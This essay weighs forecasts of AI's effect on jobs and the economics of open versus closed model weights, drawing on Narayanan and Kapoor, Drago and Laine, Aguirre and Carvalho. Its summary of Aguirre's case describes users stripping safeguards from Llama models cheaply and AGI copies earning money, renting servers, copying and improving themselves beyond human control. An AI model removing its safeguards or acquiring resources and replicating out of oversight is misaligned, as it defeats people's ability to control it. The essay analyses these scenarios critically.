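In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until something close to strong AGI exists, and that the result would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed strong AGI within ten years.

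This leaves the two sides disagreeing about whether a laboratory can build strong AGI soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't, because such a system would need long experience of the real world, which more computing power can't replace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, though they don't claim that workers could easily keep their jobs in competition with strong AGI. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't deny that today's systems spread slowly, but they expect automated AI research to overcome most of the remaining obstacles.

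Both sides expected AI to do very well on most existing tests within a few years, but thought it might still fail at ordinary errands. None of them would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on a normal website. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that most people would still have jobs early that year.

A year later, some of this agreement was gone. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI had been 2030 and Lifland's 2035. By November 2026, they and their colleagues thought that AI able to automate all white-collar work might well exist before 2028. Employers might not be using such a system even if it existed, but the forecasters are no longer confident that 2029 will look much like 2025.

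Narayanan has also changed his position a little. In September 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their account held even if AI learned to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the technology. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the account was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave self-improvement as an example. He still argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The newer wording is easier to defend, but it makes the theory less distinctive, since Kokotajlo could accept most of it.

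METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is compatible with the case for slow change. The estimate concerns invention, which Narayanan and Kapoor say can speed up without the later stages following. It counts against their more specific claim that the field is nowhere close to self-improvement, though people at Anthropic still direct the research. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale.

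### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow the term nonproliferation from nuclear arms control to describe policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Examples include bans on open-weight models, licences for developers and export controls on chips. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever holds the model. For example, a bank that phones customers before sending an unusually large transfer protects them from fraud whether the scammer wrote the message himself, used ChatGPT or ran an open-weight model at home.

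Narayanan and Kapoor's argument starts from the limited information available to a model. A criminal who wants an employee's password might use AI to search social media, choose a target and write a convincing email. None of these tasks is harmful in itself, and a model given only the request for the email can't tell a criminal from a marketing department. The developer therefore has to either turn away honest customers or help criminals. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be at the point of attack, such as mail filters, browser warnings and better-trained staff.

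If refusals stop few attackers, a developer gives up little protection by publishing a model's weights, even though others can then remove the refusals. But phishing is a favourable example for this argument. The operator of a closed model may be able to see a pattern across all of a customer's requests, and it can close the account. Some requests are also alarming on their own, such as one for help making a virus more contagious, which few legitimate users would need.

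On biological weapons, the essay points out that much of the information is already online and that attackers still need materials and equipment. Controls on materials and equipment work whether or not a terrorist uses AI. This is a good reason to strengthen those controls, but how much it supports open release depends on how good they are when a model is released.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think restriction creates its own dangers. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so a government would need ever harsher measures to enforce a ban. Meanwhile, a few firms would dominate the market. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. A society that relies on keeping models secret also has few other defenses when somebody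 steals one.

"AI as Normal Technology" supports open release only with conditions. It lists many measures that would help in any future, including early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and funding for research on risks. It puts open release in a second group, with other ways of promoting competition and giving defenders access to AI. The measures in this second group help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper says governments should pursue them "cautiously" and be ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open weights because nobody can recall them after release.

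#### The 2026 update

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan defended the policy against the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson admired their essay and accepted its account of the job market, but thought AI's risks might justify stopping companies from selling some products. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, makes clear that their case against restriction doesn't follow from slow diffusion, since attackers don't have to wait for widespread adoption. The harm attackers can do depends on whether a new capability helps them more than it helps defenders, and on how well defenders have prepared.

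Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available. They argue that restriction would gain only that much time unless governments also controlled open-weight models and the sale of access to closed ones. Nuclear arms control could focus on enriched uranium, a physical material that is hard to make and can be tracked. In their view, AI has no close equivalent, although chips are an obvious candidate. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure that cannot keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely.

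Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent comes from computer security. For years, programmers have had automatic tools that find flaws in software, including fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see what makes it crash. These tools search far faster than any person, and anyone could download them. Attackers used them, but so did the software's maintainers, who knew their own systems better and could repair what they found. Kapoor and Narayanan still admit that the early internet was rough, with fifteen-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites.

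They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. This concession deserves more weight than they give it, because a few months is ample time for a hospital that can install a fix in two weeks, provided someone tells it what to fix. Temporary restriction and resilience can then support each other, and a staged release such as Z.AI's for GLM-5.3 is an attempt to combine them.

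The weakest part of the plan in "AI as Normal Technology" is its reliance on the US government, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the problem. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices are poorly defended, and protecting them requires Congress to spend money and agencies to cooperate. They say the US government is not good at either. They think this makes restrictions look attractive, since a president can impose them alone. But developers choose when to release open weights, whether or not governments have improved these defences by then.

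### Two ways to test AI at work

Two tests from autumn 2025 tried to measure how well AI can do real professional work, whether or not employers use it, and they gave very different impressions.

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and accountants. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a care plan, and supplied the files a colleague would need. Other professionals then compared an AI's answer with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. When OpenAI launched the test, graders judged the best model, a competitor's Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the expert in just under half of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71 percent on the same measure for its own GPT-5.2.

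The Remote Labor Index, from the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests AI systems on complete freelance projects that clients had paid for, including architectural drawings, animated videos, video games and data analysis. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, met this standard on 2.5 percent of the projects.

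| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit of work** | A task from a professional's job | A complete freelance project |
| **Size** | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| **Typical output** | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Also designs, 3D models, audio and video |
| **What counts as success** | A grader rates the AI's work as equal or better | A client would accept the AI's work |
| **Best score at launch** | About 48 percent | 2.5 percent |

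The difference comes partly from the kind of work tested. Language models do best with documents, which make up much of GDPval, and worse on work such as a building plan whose drawings must all match. GDPval tasks are also well defined, whereas workers must often figure out what the task is. Human graders may prefer a clear, well-formatted report even if it contains a mistake that would matter later.

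Length also matters, because every part of a project has to be done acceptably. Suppose a project has ten parts, an AI does each part acceptably 70 percent of the time, and failures are independent. The AI would complete about 3 percent of such projects (0.7¹⁰). A model could therefore do well on a test of single tasks and nearly always fail a test of whole projects. Its score on whole projects could also rise quickly. If it did each part acceptably 95 percent of the time, it would complete about 60 percent of them.

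An employer who expects an unsupervised agent to match GDPval's result will be disappointed, while one who looks only at the Remote Labor Index may overlook how much an employee could do with AI's help. All of these scores date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are better evidence of the gap between the tests than of what AI can do now.

Neither set of launch results included an open-weight model, so they provide limited evidence about releasing model weights. If open models could complete most of these projects, a firm could automate the work without depending on OpenAI or Anthropic. General test scores are a poor substitute for testing open models on the projects themselves. Completing a freelance project also depends on the software that manages the model's files and lets it use other programs, and a developer can keep that software closed even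 when it publishes the weights.

Human help is easy to miss in demonstrations of this kind. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not shown how much of the code the agents had copied. They still saw the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. They expect people to do more work like writing that prompt.

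### What Amodei predicted

The best-known forecast of job losses came from Dario Amodei in a May 2025 interview with the news site Axios. Axios paraphrased him as saying that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in the next one to five years, meaning between May 2026 and May 2030.

The word "could" makes Amodei's forecast hard to refute, but its numbers can be checked. Losing half of entry-level office jobs would be visible in any employment survey, and 10 percent unemployment would match the worst months after the 2008 financial crisis. Nothing like this had happened when the forecast period began. Kapoor and Narayanan think the forecast is unlikely to come true, and note that in spring 2026 American unemployment was below 5 percent and economic growth was about average. But most of the forecast period still lay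 ahead, so these figures show only that the fastest version was wrong.

Thompson notes that employment and wages have risen even for radiologists, whose work once looked easy to automate. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI can't do any job from 2022 end to end, "not even translator". But that standard is too strict for measuring the effect on workers. If a tool lets five translators do what ten did before, and customers don't order more translations, five people lose their jobs even though the tool can't do the whole job. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves named translators and copywriters as occupations with substantial losses.

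### Young workers

The clearest warning sign is among people starting their careers. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study based on records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and followed employment in each by age. Since late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

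The economists' August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The gap is large for these young people, but it has not turned into a general loss of jobs.

The 19 percent gap is relative, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of those workers were dismissed. The gap would be 19 percent if employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 81 while the comparison group stayed at 100, and about the same if exposed jobs stayed at 100 while the comparison group grew to 123. A gap can also open without anyone being fired, if firms hire fewer beginners. The effect on a new graduate is much the same, but a drop in hiring would be easy to miss in layoff figures.

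AI is a plausible cause. Beginners rely more on knowledge from books and courses, which language models have absorbed, while experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down. The 2025 study found that young people's employment fell mainly where AI was used to replace work rather than assist with it. The study also compared workers within the same firm, which helps rule out that the exposed occupations were concentrated in struggling companies.

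Remote work is a rival explanation. Jobs that people can do entirely on a computer are exposed to AI, but they also moved home during the pandemic. A beginner learns a lot by sitting next to someone experienced, so a firm whose senior staff work from home may find beginners less worth hiring. Employment would then fall for the same age group in many of the same occupations, even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reported in 2025 that the pattern also appeared in occupations that can't easily be done remotely, which counts against remote work as the whole explanation. Remote work could still account for part of the gap, as could higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom, which both came at about the same time as ChatGPT.

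Even if AI caused the entire gap, the effect would be much smaller than Amodei forecast. The 19 percent is a difference between groups, and it applies to the most exposed occupations, not to all entry-level office jobs. But it concerns the people he was talking about, and it has appeared while most firms still report no use of AI.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, while the question stayed the same, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that pace, six percentage points a year, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years and all of them in 13. This is an illustration and not a forecast, because the spread of new technologies usually speeds up before it slows down.

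The share of firms using AI is also a crude measure, because a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu counts as much as a bank that has handed over its customer service to AI. Adoption by a few very large employers could therefore have a big effect on jobs while barely changing the figure, and adoption by thousands of small firms could raise it without affecting anyone's job. Hours of use and the share of work that AI completes without a person checking it would be more informative.

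### Slow change, or fast change that has not arrived

Anyone who expected AI to cause mass unemployment by now was wrong. But the record on jobs so far doesn't show whether Narayanan or Amodei is right, because both of their accounts allow for a period in which little happens.

Suppose AI displaces 1 percent of office jobs in the first year. If change is slow, it displaces another 1 percent each year, and if change is fast, the total doubles each year. After three years the totals are 3 and 4 percent, a difference that a mild recession or a change in interest rates could easily hide. After six years they are 6 and 32 percent. By the time the two cases look clearly different in employment statistics, a government has lost most of the time it had to prepare.

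Kokotajlo's account allows an even longer delay before employment changes much. If AI stays a tool until it can replace whole workers, employment might change little until then and a great deal afterward. In the Remote Labor Index example, an AI that does 70 percent of the parts of a project well replaces almost nobody who is paid for finished projects. On this view, good employment figures in 2026 offer little reassurance about later years.

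That argument is weaker than it seems, because it could be made in almost any year when little changed. People who expect fast change should be able to say what evidence would count against their view. Scores on whole projects, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, would be a good test. If AI came to complete most of those projects and clients kept hiring freelancers for years afterwards, Narayanan's theory of slow diffusion would look strong. The theory would look weak if freelancers lost most of their work within months, since freelance work has few of the regulations and long-standing routines that are supposed to slow adoption.

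Employment among experienced workers could provide earlier evidence. On Narayanan's account, firms will keep needing people to specify and check AI's work, so demand for experienced staff should hold up even as their tools improve. A fall in employment among workers in their forties in the most exposed jobs would be harder to explain by remote work or a lack of training, and would suggest that AI had begun to replace judgement as well as book knowledge.

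Any case for open models that depends on workers losing their bargaining power still rests on a forecast. But a policy on who owns and controls AI might take many years to put in place, and workers would be in a poor position to demand one after they had lost that power.

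## The Intelligence Curse and its opponents: should AI that replaces workers be open?

People have some power over employers and governments because both need their work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI able to do that work would remove much of this power, leaving states and companies with little reason to look after ordinary people. They want to spread AI as widely as possible, partly through open models. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, is the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), he also expects AGI to take over people's work, but thinks releasing it would be "one of the most irresponsible actions in history".

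### Why governments and employers invest in people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that lives on taxes gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools, roads and courts. A company short of programmers pays high salaries and may even do its employees' laundry. If AI does the same work for less, this spending no longer pays for itself.

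Drago and Laine expect companies to replace their staff from the bottom up. In their example, set in 2030, an AI system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80 percent. Most firms first stop hiring beginners, then begin layoffs, perhaps during a recession. The layoffs reach managers as AI learns to handle longer tasks. The employment gap among young American workers fits the first stage, but employment figures don't yet show the later ones.

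Many people reply that parents will always want a human teacher. Drago and Laine answer that somebody still has to fund the school, and a government that no longer gains from educated workers may decide not to. They also think the economy could carry on without ordinary customers, because the owners of AI, land and power stations could trade with one another. But supermarkets, banks and landlords would lose money if their customers lost their wages, so some powerful firms would have their own reasons to support payments to the unemployed.

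In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion from history. He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because unrest threatened their safety and stopped their factories. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and pays taxes on its profits, its wages and much of what it buys. If the family used the factory to make robots that farmed, cooked and cleaned for them, the government would have no sales or wages to tax. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

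Retired people are hard to explain on either account. They do little paid work, yet governments keep paying their pensions because they vote. Carvalho himself cites research finding that Social Security benefits explain the entire fall in poverty among older Americans, from 30 to 13 percent, between 1967 and 2000. He thinks no American government could end the programme without a political crisis. Votes can therefore protect people whose work nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who pay taxes and expect pensions themselves. It is unknown whether votes would protect a whole population that had stopped working.

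*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader danger, that people could lose influence over the economy and other important systems through many small steps, without a hostile AI or a single great breakthrough. In Drago and Laine's account a few people still benefit, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that human preferences in general could stop guiding society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part of the idea as a chain in which AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to live. Open release encourages the wider use in this chain.

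*Gradual Disempowerment* has also drawn criticism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could bring strikes, new taxes or bans long before AI had replaced everyone, and voters who still had some power would have a strong reason to use it.

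### The comparison with oil

The term "intelligence curse" is adapted from the "resource curse", economists' name for the tendency of rentier states to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A rentier state gets most of its income from a natural resource, such as oil, and little from taxing its people. Drago and Laine think part of the reason for the curse is that a ruler funded by oil doesn't need educated taxpayers. A government funded by taxes on a few AI companies would be in a similar position.

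But countries with similar resource income have turned out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 per thousand to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that autocrats share the money when they have reason to fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt this would help people in an age of AI, because a ruler with automated surveillance and drones would have less to fear.

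Drago and Laine also suggest a warning sign, a government budget that starts to look like a resource-rich state's. By their figures, oil provides about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue and mining about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's, so the sign would barely distinguish the two countries. Yet Norway is one of the richest countries in the world, while almost three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Congo is also an odd example because the $24 trillion in minerals that Drago and Laine cite is untapped, and minerals still in the ground don't give a government an income.

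Norway differs from Congo mainly in its institutions. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts, little corruption and a critical press, before it discovered oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries which were already fairly democratic did not. The record of oil in rich democracies is therefore more encouraging than the word "curse" suggests.

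Oil states are still only a partial test. If oil provides 30 percent of Norway's revenue, the other 70 percent comes from an economy in which people work. Even the harshest oil state needs soldiers, officials and people to run the wells, and Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace them too. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for other work. AI would not give them that reason, because it doesn't run out. No country has yet been able to do without its people's work altogether, so neither Norway nor Equatorial Guinea shows what would happen in one that could.

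### A plan to keep people useful

Drago and Laine don't trust institutions to resist these incentives for long. They want to change the incentives by building technology that keeps people worth investing in.

To protect against disasters, Drago and Laine first call for screening orders of synthetic DNA, testing wastewater for new diseases, and using AI to rewrite insecure software. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of resilience, but Drago and Laine also want these measures because they fear that a pandemic made with AI's help would lead governments to take permanent control of the technology.

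Next, Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make people more productive instead of agents that replace them. A plumber might fine-tune a model on thirty years of notes about the pipes in local buildings. If she kept the notes to herself, a large AI company couldn't offer the same service. Eventually, everyone would have AI agents that knew their judgement and tastes well enough to earn money for them. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

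Open models play a limited part in this plan. Drago and Laine want them mainly because of price. If a system that can do a skilled job costs $20,000 a year, a company can afford it but most individuals can't, and competition from open models would keep that situation from lasting. Drago and Laine also want open models for privacy, and they hope that open robot designs and models would let many manufacturers train robots on their own data. None of these goals requires developers to publish every model, however dangerous.

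Drago and Laine also think that restricting the AI capabilities of totalitarian states would help prevent concentrations of power. Open weights make such restrictions hard, because those states can download them too.

Cheaper AI helps workers who still have something to add but hurts those it can fully replace. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 and an AI system can do her entire job for $20,000. Her employer now has little reason to pay her much more than $20,000. If open models cut the cost of the system to $2,000, she can afford one herself, but her employer has even less reason to keep her. A worker who knows something the AI doesn't, like the plumber, gains from the lower price because she can buy a cheap assistant and still charge for her knowledge.

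Drago and Laine accept that people won't always have something to add to what AI can do. They want to prolong the period when people do, so that they have time to acquire businesses, savings and political protections. In April 2025 they wrote that, on current trends, AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability. They cited a seven-month doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, which implies about 12 doublings. At the four-month doubling time seen since 2024, those would take only four years. They expected vaguer work to take longer, so the period may not shrink by as much in most jobs, but there now seems to be less time to carry out the plan than when they wrote it.

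Carvalho raises another problem for tools meant to help people. Suppose an AI system improves from outperforming half of programmers to outperforming 85 percent of them. Teenagers then have less reason to learn programming. If fewer people become good at it, the same system may outperform 95 percent of the next generation of programmers without improving. A tool that helps today's experts could therefore reduce the number of future experts, whether or not its weights are open.

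### Aguirre's case against release

Aguirre's argument runs as follows:

1. A company publishes an AGI, or somebody steals or leaks it. Copies spread because software is easy to copy and the system is useful.
2. Users remove the safeguards, as they did soon after each release of Meta's Llama models. For Llama 2 this took about $200 in server fees.
3. Criminals, terrorists and hostile states now have expert help with weapons and hacking.
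4. Some copies start acting for themselves. They earn money, rent computers, make more copies and improve their own design. Those that gather resources outcompete those that don't, much as an invasive species does.
5. Companies and governments come to rely on AI for most work and most decisions, until no human institution is strong enough to reverse course.

He concludes that nobody should build AGI until people can definitely keep it under control.

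The first two steps are well supported, although filtered training data would make the second harder. The third step leaves out a lot. Aguirre recognises that AGI would also help defenders, but says the United States and its allies already have excellent virologists and physicists, so they would lose by giving their enemies the same expertise. That is reasonable for a military laboratory, but a small hospital without a security expert might gain more from AGI than its attackers, who already know how to break in.

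The fourth step is the most speculative. Unlike an ordinary computer virus, which can hide on a laptop, a very large model needs a lot of expensive hardware that someone has to pay for. Aguirre thinks an AGI could open a cryptocurrency wallet and rent servers. This might well work, but server companies could check who their customers were and cut off suspicious ones. Publishing the weights would make this defence more important, but not necessarily hopeless.

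Drago and Laine disagree with Aguirre partly because they expect AI to improve itself more slowly. They argue that an AI trying to seize power would meet more resistance if everyone else also had capable AI. They accept that this wouldn't help if the first such system could quickly improve itself far beyond all the others. In that case it would be better to make sure nobody created one. Whether wide release is a defence or a danger therefore depends partly on how fast automated research can go.

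Aguirre doesn't defend closed AGI either. He expects AGI to replace people at an accelerating pace even if developers keep it largely under control, and he criticises Anthropic and Google DeepMind for joining the race. His evidence on jobs is weaker than that on safeguards. He says Dario Amodei warned that AI "will wipe out half of all white-collar jobs" within five years, which overstates Amodei's forecast, since it covered only entry-level jobs.

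Aguirre's claim that open release would speed up the replacement of workers doesn't depend on AI going rogue. If competition between open models makes AI cheaper, more employers will find it worth using. The size of this effect depends on prices, and published weights may change very little for a company that already rents a closed model at a low price.

Aguirre's position is closer to Drago and Laine's than their conclusions suggest. Aguirre distinguishes powerful tools that people control from AI that works on its own, and Drago and Laine want developers to put tools ahead of agents. Both sides could accept open tools alongside a ban on releasing AGI. However, developers can't easily sort models this way, because someone else can write software that turns a published model into an agent. Drago discussed the tension between centralised AI safety and democratisation in Future of Life Institute's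 *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). He also co-founded Workshop Labs, which takes a privacy-preserving approach to AI, so he has a commercial interest in AI that serves individual users.

### What a copy is worth to someone without a job

Workers can bargain because they can withhold something an employer needs. People who own a copy of a model that anyone can download don't have this power, because even if a million of them refused to let companies use their copies, the companies would download their own.

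Drago and Laine offer a historical example that seems to favour open models. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of ordinary men, which spread power more widely. But rulers still depended on those men to use the weapons, whereas a model that can do the whole job can work without the person who holds the copy.

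Labour is also spread unusually evenly. A rich person has no more hours in the day than a poor one, so anyone who wants a lot of work done has to get other people to do it. Computing power is spread very unevenly. Suppose that everyone can use the same AI model for free, but running one AI worker takes a machine costing $50,000. A family that manages to raise the money has one extra worker, while a company that spends $5 billion has 100,000.

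Carvalho considers a future in which AGI is cheap enough for small organisations and even individuals to run. He thought this had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The leading AI companies would then lose much of their market power, he argues, and could no longer punish a country by cutting off its access. But employers would still not need workers, who would lose almost as much bargaining power as they would without this competition. The winners would be people who already had capital and connections, and they could use cheap AI to dominate other industries.

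An unemployed person could still use a copy of an open model to contest an eviction or plan a small business, and no company could cut her off. She might get the same help from a cheap closed service, but only for as long as the provider allowed it. These uses make life easier, but they don't give an employer or a government a reason to need her.

Groups can get more out of open weights than individuals can. A city, a trade union or a cooperative could buy computers and run a model for its members, giving them a share in the machines as well as the software. Countries outside the United States and China may gain the most. Carvalho warns that foreign AI companies could avoid local taxes by charging their subsidiaries high fees for intellectual property. A Kenyan bank that ran an open model on computers in Nairobi wouldn't pay those fees, so Kenya could tax more of its profit. Carvalho wants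 democratic countries to build their own AI systems for similar reasons, and open weights make that cheaper.

Open weights do less to prevent the danger described in *Gradual Disempowerment*. If ordinary incentives push every organisation to hand its decisions to AI, giving each one its own copy doesn't remove that pressure. Open weights could even increase it, since any firm that held back would then fall behind its rivals.

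### What closed control changes

Employers can still replace workers with AI when the model's weights are closed. The developer earns money by selling access, and its best customers may be companies that want to cut their wage bills. Keeping the weights closed mostly determines who gets the profit and who can set the terms of access.

Carvalho describes how those terms might get worse. A company dismisses most of its staff and reorganises around a closed model. The AI supplier then raises its price, once the company can't easily go back. This would be easier if there were only a few suppliers and they avoided competing on price. An open model of similar quality would give the company an alternative, but this would protect its owners, not the staff it had already dismissed.

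Closed models could help a government slow the replacement of workers. It could require a few large suppliers to limit certain uses, whereas with open models it would have to inspect thousands of firms running their own copies. A few large companies are also easier to tax, but they would have great influence over the government. Carvalho expects that as income tax revenue fell, governments would have to make a deal with the AI industry to fund basic services, which would give the industry a say in what those services were.

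Aguirre's case for caution as a way to prevent a takeover by uncontrolled AI doesn't depend on jobs. Closed models help protect workers only if someone with authority over the models chooses to slow replacement or share the profits, and the developer usually has a commercial interest in doing neither.

### Sharing the income instead of the weights

Drago and Laine also suggest a sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns shares in highly automated companies and pays a fixed percentage directly to citizens. Norway's fund was worth more than $300,000 per person when they wrote. A 4 percent annual return would pay each Norwegian about $12,000, which would not replace most people's wages. A fund that owned a large part of a much richer, automated economy could pay more, whether the companies in it used open or closed models.

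Drago and Laine doubt that such payments can be relied on. A country that taxed AI heavily might fall behind one that didn't, and the United States would be unlikely to send money to people abroad whose jobs American AI had taken. They also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that only war, revolution, state collapse and plague have greatly reduced it. The welfare state is a partial counterexample. Carvalho says Western governments built it because they feared revolution, and they mostly avoided one.

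Carvalho puts more weight on political institutions. He wants competition authorities to consider how much of the economy a person or company controls, as well as whether a merger would raise prices. He also proposes choosing some members of the legislature by lot. These members wouldn't run election campaigns, so a company couldn't buy influence over them by funding one. It could still try to bribe or persuade them once they took their seats, and a government that no longer needed its people could ignore the legislature.

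Any of these measures would be much easier to pass while employers and governments still need people's work. Norway had its institutions in place before the oil money arrived. Drago and Laine contrast this with Russia in the 1990s, where rapid economic change let a few oligarchs take over the country's resources. A public stake in AI companies would also be worth more to citizens if it were harder for a later government to cancel than an annual benefit, for instance because each citizen owned the shares directly and the constitution protected them.

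## Two economic studies of who gains from open release

An invented example shows where the money goes when open weights make AI cheaper. Suppose a task costs $40 when a person does it, $10 through a closed service, and $3 on an open model run by a hosting company. Computing costs $2 with either model. For simplicity, all $2 goes to the chips' owner, though in practice some would pay for electricity.

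| Per task | A person does it | Closed service | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | $40 | $10 | $3 |
| Worker receives | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| Developer receives | $0 | $8 | $0 |
| Hosting company receives | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| Chip owner receives | $0 | $2 | $2 |

The buyer saves $30 by replacing the person with the closed service, and another $7 by switching to the open model. That switch costs the developer $8 and the chip owner nothing. The $8 isn't all profit, because the developer also had to pay to train the model, and a developer that gives its model away must cover the training cost some other way.

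The worker loses her $40 whichever kind of AI replaces her, but whether she is replaced can depend on whether the model is open. Employers who use AI also have to check its answers and reorganise the office. If this costs $5 a task, either kind of AI is cheaper than she is. If it costs $32, the closed service comes to $42, which is more than she costs, but the open model comes to $35 and replaces her. Aguirre's claim that open release would speed up the replacement of workers is true in this example only when checking and reorganising cost between $30 and $37 a task.

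The chip owner may even gain from openness. If the lower price leads customers to order 300 tasks instead of 100, spending on computing rises from $200 to $600. If there aren't enough chips for all 300, buyers also bid up the price of computing, and some of what the developer used to earn goes to the chip owner as rent. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation and scarcity, shows that even with a fixed stock of chips, this rent lasts only while demand for computing strains their capacity. If chipmakers catch up with demand, or models need less computing, the rent disappears.

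### What customers actually pay

Figures from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, offer a rough check on the example. In its July 2026 announcement of the *State of Open Source AI* report, Mozilla put open models at roughly a third of AI use but only 4 percent of revenue. The example predicts a low share of revenue because open models leave most of the gain with the buyer.

The two figures seem to come from different periods, however. Shrivastava's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (2026) cites the report as saying that open models handled about a fifth of activity and earned about 4 percent of revenue between May and September 2025. Their share of use reached nearly a third only later that year. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also cites the report's figures of 20 percent and 4 percent.

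The older pair matches the results in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), a study of OpenRouter, a service that lets customers use many companies' models. Nagle and Yue measured use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and closed models had about 80 percent of them. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) reports that closed models had 96 percent of the revenue. Dividing share of revenue by share of use gives 96 ÷ 80 = 1.2 for closed models and 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 for open ones. Closed models therefore earned six times as much per token, which is also the average price difference that Nagle and Yue report.

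For open models to have a third of use but only 4 percent of revenue, closed models would have to cost twelve times as much per token. If closed models still cost six times as much, open models should bring in about 8 percent of revenue. Their share is small either way, but Mozilla's headline probably understates it.

OpenRouter also covers only a small part of the market, handling about 1 percent of global spending on this kind of service. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* quotes Nagle as saying that OpenRouter attracts people who are unusually willing to use open models. Its figures leave out ChatGPT subscriptions and models that firms run on their own computers.

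In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, attributes the revenue gap to the software that surrounds a model and controls what it can see and do. He argues that closed companies make this software hard to leave. But the sixfold price difference already accounts for the 2025 gap between use and revenue. Krikorian's argument may better explain why customers choose the expensive models.

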